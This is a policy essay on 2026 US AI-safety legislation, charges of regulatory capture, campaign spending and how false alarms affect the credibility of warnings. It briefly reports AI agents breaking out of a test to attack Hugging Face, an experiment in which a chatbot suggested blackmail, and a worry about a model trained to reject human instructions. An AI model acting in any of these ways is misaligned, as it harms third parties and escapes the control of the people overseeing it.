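The mood in the Senate changed quickly. On 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill within a week. By 16 September her publication, Semafor, judged the window before the elections "essentially shut". On 29 September Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz said he was frustrated, that "we don’t yet have bipartisan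 agreement", and that committee work would have to wait until after the elections.

Alarm drew attention to the problem, but the proposals already existed. Lieu, Moran, Obernolte and Trahan had introduced their bills in July, and Thune's group had been negotiating since at least that month. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, relaying unnamed sources, attributed an earlier delay to Anthropic's objections to the Commerce Department's enforcement powers. That evidence is thin, but it fits the later disputes over who could stop a model and how, which more fear does not settle.

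Predictions that the window is about to close also deserve some doubt. In June, Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* described the chance for action that year as closing. An election in November then created a larger opportunity.

### What the voters decided

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and describes the result as an apparent mandate to address AI. Much of the case for a mandate rests on an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

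The poll combined AI and data centres in one answer. Someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of extinction would both have agreed with it, and so might someone who wanted more data centres. The local ballot measures on data centres discussed earlier were not votes on catastrophic risk either.

Some politicians deliberately link opposition to data centres with limits on AI itself. In March Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would halt new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. William Lawrence won a Michigan House seat with a campaign centred on opposing local data centres, and he also wants a pause in AI development. His voters may have supported both positions, or they may have accepted the pause because they opposed the data centres.

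On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. No bill on catastrophic risk had advanced as far, which suggests that politicians heard the demand for this protection more clearly than the demand for action on catastrophic risk.

The new majorities also have limited power, because Trump can veto whatever they pass. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Even to get past a Senate filibuster, they would need 60 votes, including at least four Republicans.

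Trahan's revision of FRONTIER shows the difficulty. The July version would stop states from placing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Her November outline would let stricter state laws stand and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She won't need his support to win a vote in the new House, but the bill's supporters will need Republicans like him afterwards.

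Democrats also disagree about which committees should handle AI, despite the emergency language. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, while some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

### Whether haste makes bad law

Congress has passed nothing in haste on AI, so the evidence has to come from drafts and earlier crises. After the Enron scandal, Congress rushed through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that the act included rules on company boards and auditors that existing research did not support. She later recommended that crisis laws expire unless Congress renews them. John Coffee, another legal scholar, replied in 2012 that financial reform rarely passes except after a crisis,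 because the industry stays engaged after everyone else loses interest.

The drafts show signs of hurry. FRONTIER numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 but refers to them elsewhere by letter, so the definition of a frontier developer depends on a "subsection (l)" that does not exist. A committee could easily fix this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises a more serious complaint in its title. The bill devotes one line among its definitions to the official who would write the rules and license the evaluators, and Trahan's summary lists no section setting up an office to support that official.

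At least one provision has improved over time. In June, Trahan and Obernolte circulated a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance because of that clause. The July bill narrowed its override of state law, and Trahan's November outline goes much further towards what critics wanted. If Congress had rushed to pass the June draft, states would have lost the power to correct its mistakes. Haste is therefore more dangerous with an override than with a law that only sets minimum standards.

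Delay has drawbacks too, since the summer's break-ins happened while Congress was still drafting. But a fast vote would not bring immediate protection. Even if Congress passed FRONTIER in March 2027, large developers would have until March 2028 to publish their safety frameworks, well outside the six to twelve months in some of the autumn's warnings. AP reported that the campaign group Irreplaceable wants a halt to frontier development so that Congress has time to write good rules. But a compulsory halt would itself need a law, which Congress would have to pass quickly.

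### Whether catastrophe crowds out other rules

FRONTIER's history is the best evidence that the emergency framing narrows legislation. The June draft ran to 269 pages and included a title on the workforce, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have made companies report when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs. The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July kept only the draft's part on frontier models, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

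This happened before the September alarm, though, and a narrower bill is easier to pass whatever its subject. Bills on everyday harms were already moving slowly, and the alarm cannot have stopped those that had stalled before it began. In June, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed measures on copyright and fraudulent advertising only as introduced. The GUARD Act, on children and chatbots, had won a unanimous committee vote but had not become law by mid-October.

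Children's safety may even have the easier path. The White House's March 2026 framework asked Congress to protect children and keep electricity costs down, and Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats align their proposals with that framework. FRONTIER leaves state laws protecting minors in place. Jobs are in a weaker position because none of the leading proposals that AP lists for the new Congress deals with employment. They concern safety standards, evaluations, incident reports and kill switches.

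The bargaining in 2027 over a law against catastrophic AI risks could still push other rules aside. Brad Carson, whose group Public First Action campaigns for AI regulation with Anthropic's backing, told the Hindustan Times that a bipartisan law may require compromise on whether to cover only the most serious risks or also liability and children's use of chatbots. Negotiators could drop the provisions on liability and children to win Republican votes, even though the public never stopped caring about those issues.

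## The charge that warnings serve those who give them

On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, David Sacks told him to "go ahead". Sacks, formerly Trump's AI tsar, was by then co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology. His post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), argued that Anthropic and OpenAI led the field and needed nobody's permission. He accused them of wanting a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", an approval process that would override product liability, and friendly evaluators to police their competitors. If they did not slow down on their own, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

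Some critics say that AI companies warn of danger to achieve regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve them instead of restraining them. Others say that the companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous, or that campaigners and politicians profit from the fear. Each charge needs its own evidence, and some of them conflict. For example, a company that only wanted to impress customers would have little reason to ask for regulation.

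### Danger as advertising

Warnings that AI could end civilisation also make it sound capable of ordinary business work, such as accounting. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks was already complaining in May 2025 that Amodei grabbed headlines with the most sensational version of legitimate concerns. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, described one group's forecast of AI catastrophe as "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, because it helped them persuade investors that human-level AI was close.

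If that is the purpose, warnings should cluster around fundraising. By December 2025, Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare a share offering, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Amodei's September essay came about ten weeks before the shares began trading on 19 November. The company raised more than $107 billion, including private sales to other firms, in what WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls the biggest offering in history.

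The timing fits, but Amodei had been giving warnings for years. He and his co-founders left OpenAI over safety in 2021, two years before they released Claude, and he warned the Senate about biological attacks in 2023. Anyone who gives warnings that regularly will also give them in the months before a share sale. Sam Altman was talking about the end of the world in 2015, when OpenAI had nothing to sell. The earliest warnings cannot have been advertisements for existing products, though a reputation for caution may have helped Anthropic's founders raise their first hundreds of millions of dollars. People can also start out sincere and later find that they profit from their warnings.

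Anthropic repeated the warnings in its prospectus, the legal document describing its share offering. It gave 93 of the 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX had used 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. These disclosures are weak evidence of sincerity, even though they look like terrible advertising, because companies list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. More interestingly, Anthropic told investors that its public positions on AI safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracting, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which cites Politico.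 So the company at least recognised that its warnings might lose it business.

The warnings may also have driven away some of Anthropic's customers. In the Opinium survey described earlier, nearly a quarter of Britons said warnings had led them to use AI less or stop. Businesses may react differently, since Amodei has argued that they want models they can understand and control. He also says, in a passage quoted in Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers. The useful sales message is therefore that AI is dangerous and Anthropic is the careful company. Safety is part of Anthropic's brand, but that doesn't show that Amodei invented the danger.

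The charge doesn't fit OpenAI well. In September, Altman announced that the company would delay its own share offering until 2027 over safety concerns, the Los Angeles Times reported. A company using alarm to sell shares would have sold them when alarm was highest, although OpenAI was also losing a great deal of money and may have had other reasons to wait.

### Coxon's shares and his publicity

Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation post that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

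Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he wasn't trying to raise that company's value. It doesn't rule out other motives, such as fame or influence, or show that he is right, and he still had some stake in the industry through his OpenAI shares. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, credited him for the sacrifice but complained that he had offered no documents and no specific examples of negligence. That is a better criticism than speculation about his wealth.

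Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. There was certainly some planning. The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon posted. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, reports that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon. People from three campaign groups, Encode AI, the AI Policy Network and the AI Futures Project, shared the post within about 15 minutes.

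Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, traced those groups' money to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The fund's recommended grants for 2025 included $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. It also recommended $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, the AI Policy Network's sister organisation. That money is relevant to interpreting the institute's June poll, which found strong support for safety standards.

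But the newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post. The evening would have looked much the same if Coxon had planned his publicity with like-minded campaigners. If Anthropic had planned it, he would probably have spared the company, but two months before its share offering he accused it by name of acting irresponsibly. He softened this in interviews, telling Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors.

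Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that 76 percent of 3,500 sampled accounts that reposted him were foreign. Most people live outside the United States, so the figure means little without the same figure for other posts that spread as widely.

### Rules that shut out rivals

Townhall cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a precedent for regulatory capture. The board regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. In AI, capture would work through the fixed cost of compliance. If an audit cost $20 million, Anthropic would spend about 0.1 percent of its $16.3 billion in revenue from the first half of 2026, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it.

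Whether start-ups would have to pay depends on the thresholds Congress sets. Those in the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act are high enough that both would fall mainly on Anthropic and its largest competitors. Meta, which Townhall names as the most exposed rival, made over $60 billion in profit in 2025 and can afford an audit. The argument is stronger for open models, which anyone can download and the developer cannot recall. A rule requiring companies to be able to shut their models down would suit Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, much better than a company that gives its models away.

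Sacks expected delays as well as costs. In August he called Amodei's preferred regulator a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait for their licences, and predicted that China would win while models waited for approval.

He also doubts the independence of METR, which Amodei named as the kind of evaluator that should work inside AI companies. Sacks says it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Capture would be easy if people close to a company inspected it. METR's November report partly supports both sides, since its finding could alarm regulators but Anthropic kept the key data out of the published version.

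A company seeking regulatory capture should want heavy rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. Anthropic's leaked draft bill was weaker than FRONTIER, which looks more like an ordinary company's reluctance to be regulated. On 30 November, Amodei asked for stricter rules. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wanted mandatory testing by government agencies or evaluators they license, and a block on models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety. Licensing evaluators would partly answer the objection to METR. These rules would cost Anthropic money, but a delay that applies equally to every company also tends to keep the leader ahead.

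Anthropic would therefore gain from some of the rules it favours. To show that it favours them for that reason, a critic would need internal documents, or a pattern of Anthropic supporting rules only when they hurt its competitors more than they hurt Anthropic.

### Antitrust law and lawsuits

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and a pact to release better products more slowly could be such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged the problem in his September essay, writing that "for antitrust reasons, it's helpful for the U.S. government to mediate". Townhall treats this as the strongest evidence for Sacks's case. But people who sincerely wanted rival companies to slow down together would need the same help as people who wanted a cartel, so the request alone isn't evidence of either motive. The terms of an antitrust exemption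 could show the difference. An exemption limited to safety tests and training pauses, with officials present, would be hard to abuse, while one that let companies discuss prices and launch dates would justify the word Sacks used.

His claim about lawsuits has a precedent. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a medical device blocks many state-law suits by patients the device injures. An AI approval process could have a similar effect if Congress wrote it that way. But Townhall's only evidence that Anthropic wants this is that Amodei did not mention product liability in his essay. A clause protecting companies from lawsuits once they had passed an audit would be much better evidence.

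Sacks also wrote that the companies had a selfish reason to slow down, because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He may well be right, but the exposure is massive only if such an attack is a real possibility, so this part of his argument supports the warnings about hacking, though not those about extinction.

### The training delay

In September Sacks had challenged the companies to slow down without conditions. Anthropic partly met that challenge on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it would begin the main training of its next model in January instead of November, and would wait longer if safety had not improved enough. The delay did not depend on a new law or on what rivals did.

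The delay is hard to verify. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin. The company also kept releasing products, including two models ten days before its shares started trading. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had postponed training a new model by more than a month. That disclosure makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal trouble.

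Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since the rest of Anthropic's research continues, as does everyone else's. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because losing half of a three-month lead could hurt Anthropic a lot while making the world very little safer. Anthropic's willingness to accept that risk is some evidence that Amodei means what he says, but the forecast is a reason not to count the delay as much protection.

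The estimate also bears on the charge of orchestration. The AI Futures Project is one of the groups that shared Coxon's post and received money on the recommendation of Tallinn's fund, yet its forecasters played down an Anthropic announcement.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the essay was published. A major index was adding the stock at that day's close, which forced the funds that track it to buy. Critics could take the rise as proof that caution is good for business, though nobody can say how much of it was due to the essay.

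### Campaigners, creators and politicians

Some campaigners pay people with large audiences to talk about AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and, according to its website, plans to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society, so they could cover jobs as well as catastrophe.

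Audiences reward exaggeration even when donors don't ask for it. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail, and it flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from deep in the company's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. People who take sponsors' money don't always agree with them, though. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

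Extinction came last in both message tests described earlier, so campaigners who only wanted attention or donations would probably talk less about it. Many keep talking about it, which suggests that they believe the warning.

Politicians had more to gain from warning about AI in 2026. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, and dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against technology companies, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Politicians' warnings add little evidence about AI when they repeat what voters already think.

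Republicans in Congress were divided. Some of Trump's allies doubted Altman's and Amodei's motives, but Anna Paulina Luna, Nathaniel Moran and Ted Cruz answered Coxon's post with calls for regulation, according to The Daily Wire. The outlet called the whole episode "an op" but still concluded that the concerns should be taken seriously. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* likewise argued, more calmly, that people should question a company approaching a share offering without dismissing what it says.

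Critics on the left distrust the money in both camps. Public Citizen, a progressive watchdog, counts AI groups among what it calls "corporate supremacist" political committees. Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI & Digital Policy promotes fairness in AI, told the Inquirer that the influx of money had polarised policymakers at a time when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

### The money on each side

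Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the midterms. The spending totals and results below come from NDTV Profit, and most of the donation figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
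| Main known backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million (Public First Action), half from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave $1 million. Anthropic made much larger gifts to a nonprofit in the network, on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Those gifts can still help campaigns indirectly, because money for other work can free up other donors' money for elections.

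The side that wanted more regulation spent more, which doesn't fit the picture of a few campaigners facing a rich industry. It lost the most expensive race, a Democratic primary for the House in which Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent $8 million and helped to defeat him. The win rates are a poor measure of persuasion, since Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. In Florida it spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

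A budget of $100,000 a month for creators comes to $1.2 million a year, about 2 percent of what Public First spent. The older spending is much larger. Townhall says that Dustin Moskovitz, another early Anthropic investor, has put more than $1 billion into AI safety advocacy.

### The interests of people who dismiss the danger

Andreessen and Horowitz are among the largest investors in AI companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that they gave $116 million in the 2026 elections, mainly to Republicans. If their interests drive their politics, we would expect them to fund opposition to mild rules as well as bans. The campaign against Bores is consistent with that, because New York's law is mainly about disclosure. But it is also consistent with a sincere belief that differing state laws slow innovation, so their spending is no better proof of bad faith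 than Anthropic's.

Chip makers profit when companies train more and larger models, so a pause would hurt them. The limits on exports to China that Amodei supports also hurt them. But Nvidia, AMD and TSMC bought shares in Anthropic before its stock market debut, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), so they can gain from Anthropic's success whatever they think of its warnings.

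OpenAI's leaders have taken opposing sides. Altman endorsed a slower pace, while Brockman, the company's president, gave $25 million to Leading the Future. After employees objected, he dropped a plan to give another $25 million.

Sacks, who has started his own AI super PAC, also sees some dangers in AI. In remarks that circulated on 1 December, he worried that Anthropic was training a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, which he called "a recipe for Frankenstein". If Amodei's frightening language about superintelligence is suspect because it serves his case for regulation, Sacks's is equally suspect because it serves his case against Anthropic.

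### How much a motive should count

A tobacco company that says smoking is safe has an obvious motive, but the evidence that it is wrong comes from studies of smokers. Motives are useful for deciding how far to trust someone's word when there is nothing else to go on. In terms of probability, a warning should change the odds that a danger is real as follows:

new odds = old odds × *P*(warning if the danger is real) ÷ *P*(warning if it is not).

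A speaker's motive to raise alarm can make a warning nearly useless as evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. A reader might start by thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the danger is real. If a disinterested expert would give the warning 80 percent of the time when the danger is real and 20 percent of the time when it isn't, hearing it should raise the reader's estimate to 80 percent. If a speaker who profits from alarm would give the warning 90 percent of the time when the danger is real and 80 percent of the time when it isn't, the estimate should rise only to about 53 percent. The same reasoning applies to an investor who says there is nothing to fear.

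It is often unclear whether self-interest would lead someone to give warnings or withhold them. Anthropic's seven founders held shares worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, and sold about $1.9 billion worth. Their remaining shares might gain value from talk of AI's immense power, but might lose value if talk of extinction leads to new rules.

Motives matter much less when outsiders can check the claim. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and because the victim was another company, nobody has to rely on OpenAI's word that it happened. Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction is far harder to check, because it rests partly on his judgement of systems that nobody has built. When critics accused Anthropic of "safety theater", Amodei replied that people could verify some of its claims now but that others would "depend on the future", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO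 warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. It makes sense to be more sceptical of claims that nobody can verify yet. Sacks told the companies, "I don't see what you see in the lab," so his reassurances call for scepticism too.

The charge can be partly checked against the views of people with less to gain. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave extinction or a similar disaster a 5 percent chance, and most of those researchers owned no shares in Anthropic. They still have something to gain, because a field that people consider momentous attracts money and attention. The Inquirer also reports that most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of *imminent* danger to the whole species. Together, these views support taking the risk seriously more than they support the shortest timelines.

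A better check would be an evaluator that has full access to the companies' systems, does not depend on them or their investors for pay, and has the right to publish what it finds. Amodei has offered the access. Sacks's complaint about METR is a good reason for Congress to insist on financial independence and the right to publish.

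## What failed and early warnings do to the credibility of risk assessments

On 21 September 2026, a week after he first called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, Donald Trump argued for ignoring it because "the same people" who had said global warming would kill everyone in twelve years were now saying that AI would. He wrote this in a post quoted in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). It is fair to ask whether people who predicted a disaster that never came should still be believed, but Trump picked a poor example. The twelve-year figure comes from a 2018 report by the United Nations' climate panel, which found that the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent by 2030 to hold warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius. Some politicians shortened this to a claim that the world would end in twelve years, which the panel had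 not forecast. The twelve years also aren't over, and Trump named nobody who had made both predictions.

### When a quiet year counts against a warning

Suppose someone is evenly split between two views of AI. On the alarmed view, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent a decade, at a constant rate. On the other, there is no risk at all. If *s* is the chance of a quiet period on the alarmed view, then after such a period this person's confidence in the alarmed view should be

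*s* ÷ (*s* + 1).

The chance of getting through a single year is 0.9^0.1, or about 99 percent, so one quiet year should lower confidence from 50 percent to about 49.7 percent. If the warning had been of a 90 percent chance within a year, *s* would be only 0.1, and confidence should fall to about 9 percent. Confidence in the milder warning would take nearly 220 quiet years to fall that far.

A speaker therefore risks a lot of credibility by giving a high probability and a near date, and very little by being vague. In November, Paul Christiano saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months. If he meant 10 percent, a quiet half-year should lower confidence in his assessment from 50 to 47 percent. If he meant 40 percent, it should fall to about 38. His critics and supporters can each choose the reading that suits them.

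Even a confident warning can be impossible to test. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time in March 2023 that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current circumstances, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He gave a condition instead of a date, so years without such an AI are not evidence against his claim. A Fox News reporter then dropped the condition, telling the White House press secretary that an expert had said everyone would die unless AI development was paused indefinitely. Anyone who heard only that version might reasonably have concluded by 2026 that the expert had been wrong.

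A false alarm is a warning of an event that doesn't happen within the stated period, and it isn't always a mistake. Most warnings that correctly give an event a 10 percent chance will be false alarms, so a forecaster's errors become clear only over many warnings. If a forecaster gives 30 unrelated warnings at 10 percent each and none comes true, either the forecaster is exaggerating or the warnings were accurate and a result with about a 4 percent chance occurred.

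Smaller events can be much more informative than survival. Suppose the chance that AI agents would break out of a test and attack a real company this year was 40 percent under the alarmed view and 20 percent under the no-risk view. If it happened, someone with 50 percent confidence in the alarmed view should raise it to about 67 percent, far more than a quiet year should lower it. These percentages are invented, but OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face in July 2026, so it would be odd to treat 2026 as just another year that humanity survived.

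### What tornado warnings do to people

The cry wolf effect is the idea that false alarms teach people to ignore real ones. American tornado warnings are a good case for studying it, because about three in four are false alarms and the National Weather Service keeps records of them.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the local false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that had proved false. Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation rise in that ratio increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent. Longer notice before a tornado reduced casualties by about as much as false alarms increased them. They concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more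 tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of severe weather what they had done when warned, which casualty records don't show. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. But a county's ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, which makes it harder to say why they hadn't protected themselves. Most earlier research on hurricanes and floods had found no cry wolf effect.

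Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, also found no such effect when they surveyed about 4,000 adults in the south-eastern states about tornado warnings. False-alarm ratios in participants' counties averaged about 87 percent, though participants guessed 39 percent, and the true ratio did not predict whether they reported taking action. About 58 percent said a false alarm would make them more likely to follow the next warning, while 44 percent said it would make them more critical. Many also felt relieved and grateful when no tornado came. However, people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. About 30 percent of participants lived in counties where every recorded warning had been false, so there was little variation with which to detect an effect.

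The casualty study has the better outcome measure, so I would not dismiss it because of surveys that rely on people's memories and stated intentions. But the evidence is too mixed to assume that the cry wolf effect always occurs.

AI warnings also differ from tornado warnings. A tornado warning is over within the hour, and the next one comes from the same office. Warnings about AI come from hundreds of people, concern different events and may remain unresolved for decades. The burden of acting on a warning varies too. A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to half an hour in a basement or a short safety test. A long pause in AI development would do more harm, so it needs a more reliable warning.

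The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that people's impression of a record of warnings can have little to do with the record itself. Trainor and colleagues point out that the weather service has no official way to tell the public that a warning was a false alarm, so people judge from what they happen to notice. AI warnings have no official tally either, so a politician can easily invent one.

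### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and then launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets were building ICBMs much faster than the United States was. John F. Kennedy used this "missile gap" against the Republicans in the 1960 election. As with the framing of AI as a race today, the claim was that America would be at a rival's mercy unless it hurried.

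US agencies disagreed about how many ICBMs the Soviets would have. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), an intelligence memorandum, the CIA predicted in 1960 that the Soviets would have 150 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. The Air Force predicted 200, and the Army and Navy 50. The Air Force expected 700 by mid-1963. In September 1961, new information led the agencies to cut their joint estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961). The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* says that the Soviets had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960, and that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

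The Air Force gave the highest estimate, and it stood to receive many of the weapons that a gap would justify. The lowest came from the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money. Rivalry between the services seems to have influenced the estimates, but it cannot fully explain why they were too high, because even the lowest was at least double the revised estimate.

The agencies also lacked information. Spy satellites began to narrow the uncertainty in August 1960, but as Day explains in *Of myths and missiles*, definitive proof that Siberia was not full of missiles came only in late 1961. An earlier joint estimate, in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, had given a range of 140 to 200 missiles for mid-1961, but even the low end was far above the true figure.

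According to a talking paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The paper attributes the crisis to the impression that Soviet missile tests and space flights made on the public, legislators and the estimators themselves. The agency had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though Sputnik really had frightened people.

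The September 1961 revision was top secret. The public got a clearer picture in October, when the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, described America's nuclear superiority in a speech. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Claims about China's position in AI deserve similar caution because they depend partly on unreleased models.

### The year 2000 problem

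Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power grids and air traffic control could fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. Only scattered faults followed, including one in a system that processed American spy satellite images.

People still disagree about why Y2K caused so little trouble. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending was wasted, since countries and small organisations that had done little fared about as well as those that had done a lot. Engineers who worked on the repairs reply that they found and fixed many real faults. Countries that did little may also have benefited from fixes that software suppliers had already made for all their customers. Both sides could be partly right, since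 repairs to a bank's central computers may have prevented serious trouble while expensive checks on office equipment may have prevented almost nothing.

The night would probably have been quiet whether the repairs had worked or the danger had been small, so the outcome could not show which was true. The engineers had better evidence from before the deadline, when they set the clocks on test systems forward to 2000 and watched what broke. AI companies can keep the same kind of record so that people can tell successful prevention from a false alarm. If a company finds that a model helps novices make a weapon and then adds safeguards, it can publish the results from before and after, leaving out the dangerous details.

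### A senator's mistake about ChatGPT

In March 2023 Senator Chris Murphy posted that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He wrote that nobody had programmed it to learn this and that it had "decided" to do so. He ended the post with a warning, "Something is coming. We aren't ready."

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that every sentence of the post was incorrect. She explained in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* that ChatGPT is a statistical model of its training text, which included plenty of chemistry, and that it does not decide to learn anything. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House adviser, told VentureBeat that the post was fear-mongering that drew attention from existing harms, such as automated systems that led to Black taxpayers being audited at three times the rate of white taxpayers. He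 also alleged an organised campaign to spread such fears, but said he did not know who was behind it. According to Vice's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can't Decide to Do Anything*, a note that Twitter users added to the post called ChatGPT "a system of averages".

Murphy replied that he had been using shorthand and was not talking about AI destroying humanity. He accused his critics of trying to bully policymakers out of regulating technology. His mistake had started a quarrel with people who might have helped him write a bill. Mitchell found the accusation ironic, because she and many of the other critics wanted the same transparency from AI companies that he did.

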